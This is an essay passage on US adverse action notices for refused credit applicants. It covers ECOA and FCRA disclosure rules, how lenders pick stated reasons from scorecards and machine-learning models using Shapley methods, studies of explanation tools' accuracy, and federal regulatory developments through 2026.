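# Procedural Justice and the Right to Contest Automated Credit Decisions: What Adverse Action Notices Give the Rejected Applicant

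## How credit is refused and what the law makes lenders say

In the United States, federal law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to send an adverse action notice, a letter that gives the specific principal reasons for the decision or explains how to obtain them. The legal term "adverse action" mostly refers to refusals of credit, but it also covers certain unfavourable changes to credit that a person already has.

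Ruth, an invented applicant, is 23, works as a pharmacy technician, and moved to Dayton five months ago for the job. She has had one credit card for eleven months and has never paid it late. She applies online for a $6,000 loan, and two weeks later she receives a letter turning her down. Under "Principal reasons", the letter lists "Length of residence" and "Limited credit experience". It also gives her credit score, 668, and the address of the company that supplied it, and explains how to dispute errors in her credit report.

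The letter contains no errors for Ruth to correct. She has lived in Dayton for five months and has borrowed for eleven. She can't lawfully lengthen either period except by waiting, and she needs the money now. What use is a reason she cannot change? Perhaps the lender owes it to her anyway as a matter of procedural justice, which concerns the fairness of how a decision is made, not of its result. Perhaps it gives her some ground for contesting the refusal. Or its value may lie less in helping Ruth than in making lenders more careful. The answer depends a good deal on what the lender did with her application and how much of that the law requires it to disclose.

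### From application to refusal

A credit score is a prediction about repayment, expressed as a number. To build one, analysts search the records of many past borrowers for the facts that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. Ruth's score of 668 came from a consumer reporting agency (commonly called a credit bureau), which collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders as credit reports. Her lender also computed its own score, using facts from the application form that a bureau's score leaves out.

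The simplest kind of scoring model is the additive scorecard. Each fact about the applicant earns a number of points, and the lender approves the application if the total reaches a cut-off. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules on consumer credit, publishes sample letters for lenders to send applicants. One letter, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, describes a scoring system that "assigns a numerical value to the various items of information" in an application. Ruth's scorecard might look like this, with invented numbers:

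| Item | Ruth's record | Her points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 months | 10 | 45 |
| Age of oldest credit account | 11 months | 15 | 60 |
| Payment record | No late payments | 75 | 75 |
| Debts in relation to income | Low | 50 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | One | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **180** | **280** |

The score is S = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where pⱼ is the number of points for item j, and the lender approves if S is at least the cut-off c. Suppose c is 200 and Ruth scores 180, even with full marks for her spotless payment record. Several years at the same address would have earned her 45 points for residence instead of 10, for a total of 215. She would also have been approved if she had a long-held account.

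Because the points add up, anyone with the table can see how many points she lost on each item. Machine-learning models don't allow this. A common type combines hundreds of small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that a computer works out from the data. In such a model, five months at an address might count heavily against someone who has also just changed jobs, but hardly at all against someone who has been paying off a car for years. Because no table lists a fixed number of points for each item, the lender needs another method to work out which factors mattered most.

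Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about models that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if a person who inspects it still cannot follow its rules, and nonintuitive if the rules are clear enough but rest on a statistical pattern that intuition cannot make sense of. Ruth's scorecard is not inscrutable, since she could add it up herself, but it is not obvious why five months in Dayton should predict that she will default. One could invent an explanation about people who move often, and it might be right, but the points came from a correlation, not from that explanation. Selbst and Barocas argue that American notice laws deal almost entirely with inscrutability. If so, an accurate letter can tell Ruth which factor led to her rejection without explaining why that factor should matter.

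The cut-off differs from the points because the lender chooses it, weighing the profit on loans that borrowers repay against the losses on loans that they don't. The lender can change it from one month to the next without learning anything new about any applicant. At a cut-off of 175, Ruth would have her loan. So part of the reason for her refusal has nothing to do with her, and the letter will not mention it. The federal rules treat a statement that the applicant missed the qualifying score as insufficient on its own. That is a sensible guard against uninformative letters, but one effect is that notices tend to present a refusal as a shortcoming in the applicant's file, even when the lender's willingness to take risks decided the outcome.

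### Two statutes, two disclosures

Two federal statutes govern Ruth's letter, and the lender has to satisfy both.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating on protected characteristics. At first these were only sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The amendments also required lenders to give reasons for adverse action. Under the codified text, the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021), a statement of reasons meets this requirement "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, or refusing to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, requested. It does not include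 refusing further credit under an existing arrangement to a borrower who is already behind on it.

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, sets the procedure. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, or within 30 days of taking adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account. If the lender makes a counteroffer, say 2,000 dollars instead of Ruth's 6,000, and she does not accept it, the lender has 90 days from the counteroffer to send the notice. The notice must contain the lender's name and address, the name and address of the federal agency that supervises the lender, and a paragraph stating ECOA's ban on discrimination.

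A lender may give its reasons in the first letter or use that letter to tell the applicant that she has a right to them. In the second case, she learns the reasons only if she asks within 60 days, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give all of this information orally. Businesses with annual revenue above 1 million dollars get the reasons only if they ask in writing.

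The second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), governs credit reports and gives people a right to dispute errors in them. A lender must notify the applicant when it bases adverse action, in whole or in part, on information in such a report. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and related information, including the key factors behind the score. The lender must also name the bureau, give its address and telephone number, and explain that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot supply the reasons for it. Finally, the lender must tell the applicant that she has a right to a free copy of the report if she asks for it within 60 days, and a right to dispute with the bureau anything inaccurate or incomplete.

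What an applicant can find out under FCRA depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at their rental history. The lender must identify the company that supplied the history if it came in a consumer report. If the lender got it by telephoning the landlord, the borrower has only the right to ask in writing, within 60 days, for the nature of the information.

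The two statutes' disclosures are easy to confuse. Ruth's letter gives two principal reasons near the top and a list of key factors below her credit score of 668, and some of the wording may overlap. But the key factors explain the bureau's score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. Ruth's length of residence came from her application form and played no part in her score. A lender that sent her only the key factors would not have explained its own decision.

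The ECOA and FCRA disclosures therefore cannot substitute for each other. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rule, a lender does not give its reasons under ECOA by disclosing only that it used a credit report, or by listing the key factors behind the score. FCRA requires up to four of those factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is among them. If a lender refuses an application because the credit report shows overdue debts, it must write that the overdue debts were the reason.

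### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards or policies. Most of the detail is in the official comments that the CFPB publishes alongside the regulation.

The most demanding of these is that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. The main sample form, C-1, has a checklist of 23 reasons, from an incomplete application to the value of the collateral, with a blank line for anything else. Both of Ruth's reasons are on it, and so is "No credit file". In its notes to the forms, the CFPB warns that ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender actually used some other factor. In the CFPB's example, a lender that counts references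 from banks but disregards those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the vaguer phrase might get another finance-company reference, which would not help her.

The accuracy rule also applies to newer kinds of data. Some lenders now look at the money flowing in and out of an applicant's bank account, and the checklist, which reflects older practice, may have no suitable line for what they find there. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for bank compliance staff) notes that these lenders can change the list or add to it. They will often have to do so to state their reasons accurately.

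When a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may only give reasons that come from factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The comment's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even though an applicant may see no connection between the age of a car and the repayment of a loan. The rule requires a faithful explanation, one that accurately represents what the scoring model did in the case at hand. It makes no exception for factors that are odd or embarrassing, or for factors outside the applicant's control, meaning those she could not alter by any lawful action within the time that matters. Although Ruth can do nothing about "Length of residence", her lender could not have replaced it with a less important factor that she could work on.

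The comments don't require a specific number of reasons, but they state that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a refusal had six principal reasons, this advice would conflict with the duty to disclose every one. The word "principal" is probably meant to prevent this, since the sixth most important factor in a decision will rarely be a principal one. The comments also let lenders choose among methods for ranking the factors, so which ones must be disclosed is less settled than the strict language suggests.

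The rule makes a large concession to lenders, who need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Ruth can easily tell that her residence was too short, but an applicant given "Type of occupation", one of the reasons in the sample letter for scored refusals, cannot tell which occupations score better or by how much. Ruth still does not learn how many months would have sufficed, how far below the line she fell, or whether her short residence alone was enough for a refusal. Some of the sample letters give more detail than the rule requires. One has a line for employment that "is not of sufficient length to qualify", and lenders may copy this wording but do not have to.

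When a loan officer rather than a scoring system makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed in the applicant's record. When a lender combines a score with human review, the reasons come from whichever stage the applicant failed. If the score falls between pass and fail and an officer then turns the applicant down, the reasons come from both stages.

Some lenders also refuse applicants automatically because of a single fact, which they must then disclose. The comment's examples include bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender, and being a minor. A seventeen-year-old can do even less about her age than Ruth can about the reason she was given, but the lender must still disclose it.

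### What Congress wanted from the notice

The duty to give reasons is now fifty years old. The people who wrote it explained fairly clearly what they hoped it would do, mainly in *Equal credit opportunity act amendments of 1976* (1976), the report of the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs that accompanied the bill in January 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook reprints the central passage.

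The committee's first argument was that lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions will "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices", and it thought nothing less would discourage them. Any deterrence happens before the lender decides, so it does not depend on Ruth acting on her letter or even opening it.

The other arguments were about the applicant. Until then, a lender could simply tell rejected applicants that they did not meet its standards. Now they would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", which the committee expected to have a wide educational benefit. Its examples were a short residence in the area, a recent change of employment, and already over-extended finances.

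Those examples are surprising. An over-extended borrower can pay down debts over time, but nobody can undo a recent change of employment, and the first example is almost exactly Ruth's. So by education the committee cannot have meant only a list of things to fix. It may have meant that a newcomer who learns the reason can wait a year and reapply with some confidence, or look for a lender that gives less weight to addresses. Looking for another lender fits with another benefit the committee claimed for the notice, healthier competition among lenders.

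The committee also thought that reasons would help applicants correct mistakes when a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information. When the reason is a fixed characteristic, this may be its most practical use. Suppose Ruth had lived in Dayton for six years, but someone had entered the wrong date. Seeing "length of residence" on the notice would alert her to the error.

Officials in the executive branch made a similar case. The White House file on the bill, *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, includes a memorandum from the consumer affairs office of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Its general counsel wrote that having to explain their decisions would give lenders an incentive to rely only on relevant criteria. He added that a person who knew why she had been refused could more easily check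 her credit report and pursue her remedies under FCRA. He expected the extra cost to be negligible because FCRA already required nearly all of these lenders to send some kind of notice.

According to President Ford's draft signing statement, in the same file, a person refused by a lender "is entitled to know of the reasons for the denial". The statement does not mention deterrence, education or errors. One line in a draft should not be given much weight, but it offers the only one of these justifications that applies to Ruth's letter as it stands, since every fact in the letter is correct and none can be changed.

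The committee wanted applicants to learn where *and how* they fell short, but the official comments excuse the lender from describing how, so a lender can comply in full with two words on a form. Courts have nonetheless taken the purposes seriously. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court called the notice provisions perhaps the most significant of the 1976 amendments.

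### The position in December 2026

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB explained how these rules apply to machine learning. It said that a lender must give specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them accurately, and that the lender cannot use the technology's complexity or opacity as a defense. If a complex algorithm prevents a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, the Bureau said, ECOA and Regulation B do not permit the lender to use it. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list, *Withdrawn Guidance*.

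The withdrawal of the two circulars left the statutes, the regulations and the official comments unchanged. The Bureau withdrew them along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center, which advises lawyers who represent consumers, published an analysis of all 67 that month. It found that the Bureau had objected to guidance in general, as a burden on industry, without criticising any particular interpretation (NCLC 2025). The centre is hardly neutral, since its readers bring cases against lenders, but the legal point is hard to dispute. The 2022 circular based its conclusion on the text of ECOA and Regulation B, which is still in force and contains no exception for complicated models.

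The practical loss may be larger, because a legal duty can remain in force while the chance that anyone checks compliance falls. The Bureau announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance, and it cited its own shrinking enforcement work as one reason for needing less guidance.

Nothing since then has removed the duty to give reasons. The Bureau amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026, and two organisations sued over the changes in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists three protections that the suit seeks to restore, and the duty to give reasons is not among them. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. A proxy is a permitted factor that carries information about a protected characteristic. Length of employment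 is on the sample checklist, a few lines above Ruth's length of residence.

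## How lenders choose the reasons they state

To explain why a score was too low, a lender has to compare it with something. Ruth earned only 10 of the 45 points available for residence, but if most successful borrowers earn about 12, her residence hardly explains why the lender approved them and refused her. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one comparison, and the choice can change the reasons an applicant reads. When a lender uses machine learning, two facts may also lower a score only in combination, and someone has to decide how much of the reduction to attribute to each.

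### Two lawful lists from one scorecard

The CFPB's comments describe two ways to choose reasons for a scored refusal. In both, the lender compares the refused applicant's points on each item with the average for a group of applicants, and reports the items on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The group is either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or everyone who applied.

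Owen, another invented applicant, scores 175 with a lender whose pass mark is 220. Bold type marks his four largest shortfalls in each comparison.

| Item | Owen's points | Average of those who just passed | Owen's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Owen's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 70 | **15** |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | **20** | 40 | **25** |
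| Card utilisation (share of card limits in use) | 30 | 40 | **10** | 42 | **12** |
| Time at address | 10 | 25 | **15** | 18 | 8 |
| Age of automobile | 20 | 32 | **12** | 30 | **10** |
| Income against debts | 45 | 30 | −15 | 33 | −12 |
| **Total** | **175** | **222** | **47** | **233** | **58** |

The lender could lawfully send Owen either of two letters, depending on whom it compares him with. If it compares him with people who barely passed, the letter will list length of credit history, time at address, age of automobile and card utilisation. If it compares him with all applicants, payment history will replace time at address.

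The lists differ because people who only just pass are not typical applicants. In this example, they scored lower than the average applicant on payment history and higher on time at one address. Compared with them, Owen has a nearly normal payment record but moved unusually recently. His payment record is poor compared with that of all applicants, while his time at his address is fairly ordinary.

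The comparison with people who just passed seems closer to telling a refused applicant what he wants to know, which is how he differed from those who were approved. The other list may still be more useful to Owen. He already knows when he moved, but he may not know that his credit report shows a late payment, which he can dispute if it is a mistake.

The comments require a lender to disclose every factor that was a principal reason. But payment history is Owen's second-largest shortfall in one comparison and his fifth-largest in the other, so whether the lender must disclose it depends on which comparison the lender chose. The lender does not have to tell Owen which one it used.

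Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. The comment does not define similarity, so it is unclear whether Owen's two lists, which share three reasons out of four, are similar enough. A lender that compared each applicant's points with the maximum available, which is the natural way to read Ruth's scorecard, would have to show that its results were substantially similar. They might not be, because an item worth many points can produce a large shortfall for nearly everyone.

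The averages can also go out of date. The comment lets a lender calculate them either while developing the scoring system or while using it. Suppose the average score for time at address among all applicants has risen from 18 to 21 since the lender built its scorecard. With the new average, Owen's shortfall on that item is 11 instead of 8, so "time at address" replaces "age of automobile" in his letter, even though nothing about Owen or his score has changed.

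### One point short, and a residence score that reverses

Owen needs 45 more points to reach 220. No single item on either list accounts for that gap, and raising any two of them to the average would still leave him short, so each reason explains only part of the refusal.

The opposite case is an applicant who misses the pass mark by a single point. Every factor on which she scored below the maximum is then a reason for the rejection, even if she beat the average on it, because one more point would have changed the result. A lender can still rank her shortfalls from the average and print the top four, but the ranking has little to do with the outcome. A factor on which she was one point below average mattered as much as one on which she was twenty below. The comments' advice to stop at about four reasons keeps the letter short, but in this case it also makes the letter somewhat arbitrary.

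A stated reason can also mislead when the points for an item fall and then rise again. For example, a scorecard might award 20 points for less than a year at an address, 10 for one to four years and 30 for anything longer. An applicant who has been in her flat for two years and reads "length of residence" will assume that she has not been there long enough. She is partly right, but she would also have scored higher in her first year there. If Ruth's lender used a scorecard like this, waiting a year to reapply would lower her score by 10 points.

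Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. Without that explanation, the applicant may have to guess whether a higher or lower value would have helped, and on a scorecard like this one, the obvious guess can lead them to do the wrong thing.

### Dividing up a machine-learning score

Owen's lender could subtract one column of points from another, but a machine-learning model has no such columns. An increasingly common solution comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the gains of a joint venture among partners who may achieve more together than apart. He proved that only one scheme satisfies a few reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that a partner who adds nothing gets nothing. In credit scoring, the partners are facts about the applicant, and the scheme divides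 the reduction in the score among them.

Nair, Feng and four colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo adapted the scheme to refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They assume a lender that uses a model to estimate the probability p that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone for whom p exceeds a threshold. The calculation uses the log-odds, f = ln(p / (1 − p)), because credit models usually take a simpler form on that scale. A higher f means a higher risk of default.

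The lender begins by choosing a reference profile, a full set of values for an applicant whom the model would approve. It then turns the reference profile into the refused applicant one factor at a time, and records how much f changes at each switch. If the factors' effects simply add up, the order of the switches makes no difference, and the procedure comes down to the kind of subtraction in Owen's table, with the reference profile in place of the averages. If the factors interact, the order does matter. So the lender works through every possible order and credits each factor with its average change. With two factors there are only two orders, and the share of factor 1 is

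E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] }

where D marks the declined applicant's value and A the reference profile's. The first bracket is the change when factor 1 switches after factor 2, and the second is the change when it switches before. For K factors, the share of factor k is

Eₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S and k switched) − f(only S switched) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors and |S| is the number of factors in the set. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The shares add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the reference profile. This version, which uses a single reference profile, goes by the name Baseline Shapley. It requires 2ᴷ scores, about a million for twenty factors, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable.

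They tested the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten facts about each, designed to resemble real credit bureau data. The threshold for refusal was a default probability of 0.25, and the reference profile, at the 75th percentile on every fact, had a probability of 0.016. Like Ruth, one refused applicant had a clean but short credit record. This person had no late payments and a default probability of 0.294, not far over the threshold. The short time since they first had credit accounted for about 60% of their gap from the reference profile, and three credit inquiries in the past year accounted for another 31%.

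Another refused applicant had a default probability of 0.858, with four accounts at least 30 days late in the past year, two 60 days late in the past six months, and money still overdue. When the researchers treated these as separate factors, they took three of the four largest shares. A four-line letter would have complained about late payment three times. So the researchers grouped related facts and switched each group as a block. Late payment then accounted for 76% of the gap and length of credit history for 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because the size of this person's balances counted slightly in their favour.)

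Grouping related facts also avoids the problem that switching them one at a time creates applicants who could not exist, such as someone with two accounts 60 days late in the past six months but none 30 days late in the past year. A model's predictions for such applicants are unreliable.

Nair and colleagues don't prescribe a reference profile, since the arithmetic works with any profile. They report that lenders commonly set every factor at or near its best value, and they suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest profile that the model would have approved. This would give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have led to approval. But the approval line is only an estimate, and they expect that using a different reference profile for each applicant would be hard to explain to customers.

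The choice of comparison profile matters more than the paper's neutral treatment suggests. The profile in its example is so good that an applicant could fall well short of it on some factor and still get the card. A factor's large share of the gap between the applicant and this profile therefore measures distance from an excellent customer, which is not quite the same as a reason for refusal.

Nair and colleagues argue more firmly that if lenders expect risk to rise or fall steadily with some measure of creditworthiness, the model should never reverse that direction, because a model that does cannot produce a reasonable explanation. Under this rule, a lender that expected longer residence to mean lower risk could not use a scorecard whose residence points fall and then rise. In their simulation, the constraint did not worsen the model's predictions. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1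 is perfect, a neural network with the constraint scored 0.797 on new data, against 0.787 for one without it.

They also object to sudden jumps. When a model's score changes in steps, two applicants with almost identical records can land on opposite sides of a step, and the gap between their scores does not shrink as their records become more alike. This objection applies to much existing practice, since traditional scorecards often sort people into bands and models made of decision trees also work in steps.

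### What a faithful list of reasons has to get right

The comments require reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that this requirement is incomplete, because a list of factors can mean several things. It might mean that the score would improve if these factors were better, or that these factors are enough by themselves to produce the bad score. Researchers have built tests based on each reading, and the tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

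The readings can give different results for the same letter. Suppose a model penalises applicants only if they have both a short credit history and high card utilisation, and a letter names only the short history. A longer history would remove the penalty, so the letter passes the test of whether changing the named factor would improve the score. It fails the test of whether that factor is enough on its own, because the model doesn't penalise a short history without high utilisation.

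Shanklin and colleagues then worked out what test of accuracy is implicitly applied by the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The test replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference profile's values. For each group, it records how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the factors named in the letter were in the group. With suitable weights on the groups, choosing the factors with the largest Shapley shares is mathematically the same as choosing the letter for which those two quantities correlate best. That standard is sensible if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap, but nothing in Regulation B or the comments requires that meaning.

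In their numerical example of what can go wrong, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency (overdue debt) adds 3 by itself, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under Baseline Shapley | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone improves |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
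| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card utilisation | 2 | 4 |

Whichever of the two interacting factors switches last gets the whole 4, and each is last in half of the orders, so each receives 2. A letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure is a mistake in the credit report, correcting it would help the applicant more than removing either factor in the letter, but the letter gives her no reason to check it.

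The case depends on a letter with only two reasons, since a letter with four would name every factor in the table. But real models have many more factors, so the same problem can arise just below fourth place in a four-reason letter. Ranking factors by the last column of the table might avoid it, but Shanklin and colleagues show that this method fails in a different case. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, improving only one achieves nothing, so both score zero and neither appears in the letter. The paper offers no rule that handles both cases.

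The comments do not resolve this either. Both of their approved comparisons start from the applicant's score on each factor, but a short history that matters only in combination with high utilisation has no score of its own. The lender can split the joint effect between the two factors, as the Shapley method does, or treat it some other way. It is hard to say which result would be "substantially similar" to that of an approved comparison, because neither comparison can be made in this case.

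Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the approval line, because the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and because she should learn where she fell short of qualifying. They also point out that one of the comments' examples uses applicants who just passed. The same argument would make that the better comparison for Owen, although the comments treat the two comparisons as equal.

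### How well explanation tools perform

Blattner and Spiess (2023) tested such tools earlier, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase. Using credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, the team built models of varying complexity, from a logistic regression (a traditional statistical model) with 44 inputs to a neural network and a large set of decision trees that could use up to 652 inputs. They then selected 3,000 people to whom the tree model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as rejected applicants. Five companies that sell explanation tools named four drivers of the decision for each person, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

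Most of the tools used either SHAP or LIME. SHAP is related to the Wells Fargo method but averages over many people's records instead of using one reference profile. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to one applicant's, and derives the explanation from that simpler model.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and Spiess used two indirect tests. In the lookalike test, they took each rejected applicant, found another who closely matched on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model approved that person. If it often did, something other than the four inputs must have been important. In the improvement test, they changed the four inputs in a favourable direction where they could, and counted how many applicants the model then approved. The averages below include only the SHAP tools that picked the inputs raising predicted risk the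 most.

| Method of choosing four inputs | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Applicants who crossed the line, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Applicants who crossed the line, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the LIME tools were not much better than choosing inputs at random. In some cases, changing the inputs they named raised the predicted risk. They did far better on the logistic regression. This fits a warning by Nair and colleagues that a local linear approximation will not work when a refused applicant is far from the reference point. Small decisions about how to use SHAP also mattered. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so an input that had helped the applicant could appear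 among the reasons for refusal. One of these tools had 24% of its lookalikes approved.

In the good SHAP results, the model also refused 96% of people who matched a rejected applicant on the four named inputs, but improving those inputs got only 13% of rejected applicants approved. This is partly because some applicants were far past the cutoff for refusal. The rest is due to correlation between inputs. A person who matches an applicant on four inputs will probably resemble them on dozens of others that the model also uses. The four inputs therefore identify the kind of credit record the model refuses, but they account for only part of the refusal. A letter based on them could describe the applicant's file accurately without explaining much of what moved the score.

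The companies also attempted the harder task of finding each applicant a feasible way to be approved within a year. For the complex models, the changes they proposed were often not enough unless they altered many inputs or altered them by impractical amounts.

Blattner and Spiess checked whether different tools identified the same reasons for the same refusal. On the logistic regression, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 inputs out of four. On the complex models, they agreed on 1.8, while pairs of LIME tools agreed on only 0.3. Some of this disagreement is trivial, such as when one tool lists balances on all cards and another lists balances on store cards. Grouping the inputs into broader categories, such as "loan balance" or "severe delinquency", raised agreement between the better SHAP tools on complex models to about 2.3. Blattner and Spiess consider this encouraging,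 and found that many of the remaining mismatches were between closely correlated inputs. Still, nearly two of the four reasons depend on which of the better tools the lender uses.

After a tool has identified the inputs, the lender has to translate them into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear on notices. The companies in the tests could not attempt this step because the credit bureau had disguised many of the inputs' names. The translation could make a large difference, because a lender may have to reduce hundreds or thousands of inputs to four phrases. Blattner and Spiess note that broad phrases can be easier for applicants to understand. Such phrases also help lenders reduce their regulatory uncertainty and avoid revealing to competitors how they judge risk.

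These tests did not include any language models. A lender that used a language model to judge applications could ask it to write out its reasons, but good results for SHAP on a fixed list of inputs would not be evidence that those written reasons matched what determined the decision.

### What federal supervisors have said

The January issue of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers selected examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models. Anderson, Narod and Crawford (2025) summarise the findings for a law firm that represents lenders, in *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models*. Examiners found that certain institutions had not done enough to ensure that their adverse action notices complied with the law, and directed those institutions to test their methods for identifying principal reasons.

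This finding concerns the lenders' checks and does not establish that any particular applicant received a false reason. But it is worrying because some commercially available methods did little better than chance on complex models in the FinRegLab results, and a lender that has never tested its method would not know whether it had bought one of those. The instruction to test is also harder to follow than it sounds, since the lender must first decide what a correct list of reasons would be.

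The Bureau's 2022 circular on complex algorithms, which it has since withdrawn, reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate a model. According to Blattner and Spiess, the circular did not say how to do this.

The most recent federal guidance comes from a different regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in ordinary business. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC took the term from a recent executive order and uses it for what most people call artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses.

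Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to adjust their scrutiny to the importance of each use. A bank may classify a system's risk by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Regulation B and its comments therefore remain the standard for stated reasons, and lenders keep all the freedom these rules give them in choosing a method.

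Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month, saying it ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A bank that sends unclear reasons breaks Regulation B whatever the OCC tells its examiners, so the complaint is about whether anyone will check the reasons banks give. Owen could not check his own, because either of his two possible letters would seem plausible to him and he would have no way to find out that the other existed.

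## Which characteristics are outside an applicant's control

Owen's two possible letters list five factors between them. If he has savings, he can lower his card utilisation within weeks by paying down a balance. He could replace his old car, but probably only by taking out the kind of loan he has just been refused. His time at his address and his credit history will lengthen by themselves. He can't undo a late payment from two years ago. How much control he has over each factor depends on how soon he could change it and how much that would cost.

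### Control as a matter of degree

A factor is outside an applicant's control if she could not lawfully change it before she needs the money, and how soon she needs it depends on what it is for. Ruth needs her $6,000 now, so having only five months of residence is a serious obstacle, but it would hardly matter to someone who plans to buy a house in three years.

Control is better treated as a matter of degree. A factor is further outside an applicant's control the longer it would take her to change it and the more she would have to give up. A definition that ignored cost would put a newer car within everyone's control, but no particular price marks the point at which a change becomes unaffordable, and the same price may be trivial for one applicant and impossible for another.

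Some applicants can also change the same factor more easily than others for reasons unrelated to money. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender that considers credit history must count accounts that an applicant and her spouse may both use. If she asks, it must also consider accounts in her spouse's name that she can show reflect her own creditworthiness. A married applicant with a thin file may therefore be able to offer a longer history immediately, while Ruth, who is single, has only her eleven months.

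An applicant also has to know that a factor counts in order to act on it. Owen would probably never guess that his lender scores the age of his car, and he can hardly act on that until he learns it from a letter. Even then, acting on it might not get him the loan, since some models reject certain applicants whatever changes they are able to make.

American lawyers have argued for decades about a similar idea, immutability, mostly in disputes over discrimination. In *Suspect Classifications, Immutability, and Moral Responsibility*, Gentithes finds that arguments based on immutability are too rigid, because the evidence on sexual orientation does not divide neatly into "immutable" and "malleable". The facts in a credit file are even harder to sort this way.

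### Why an applicant may be unable to change a factor

| Kind of factor | Example | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
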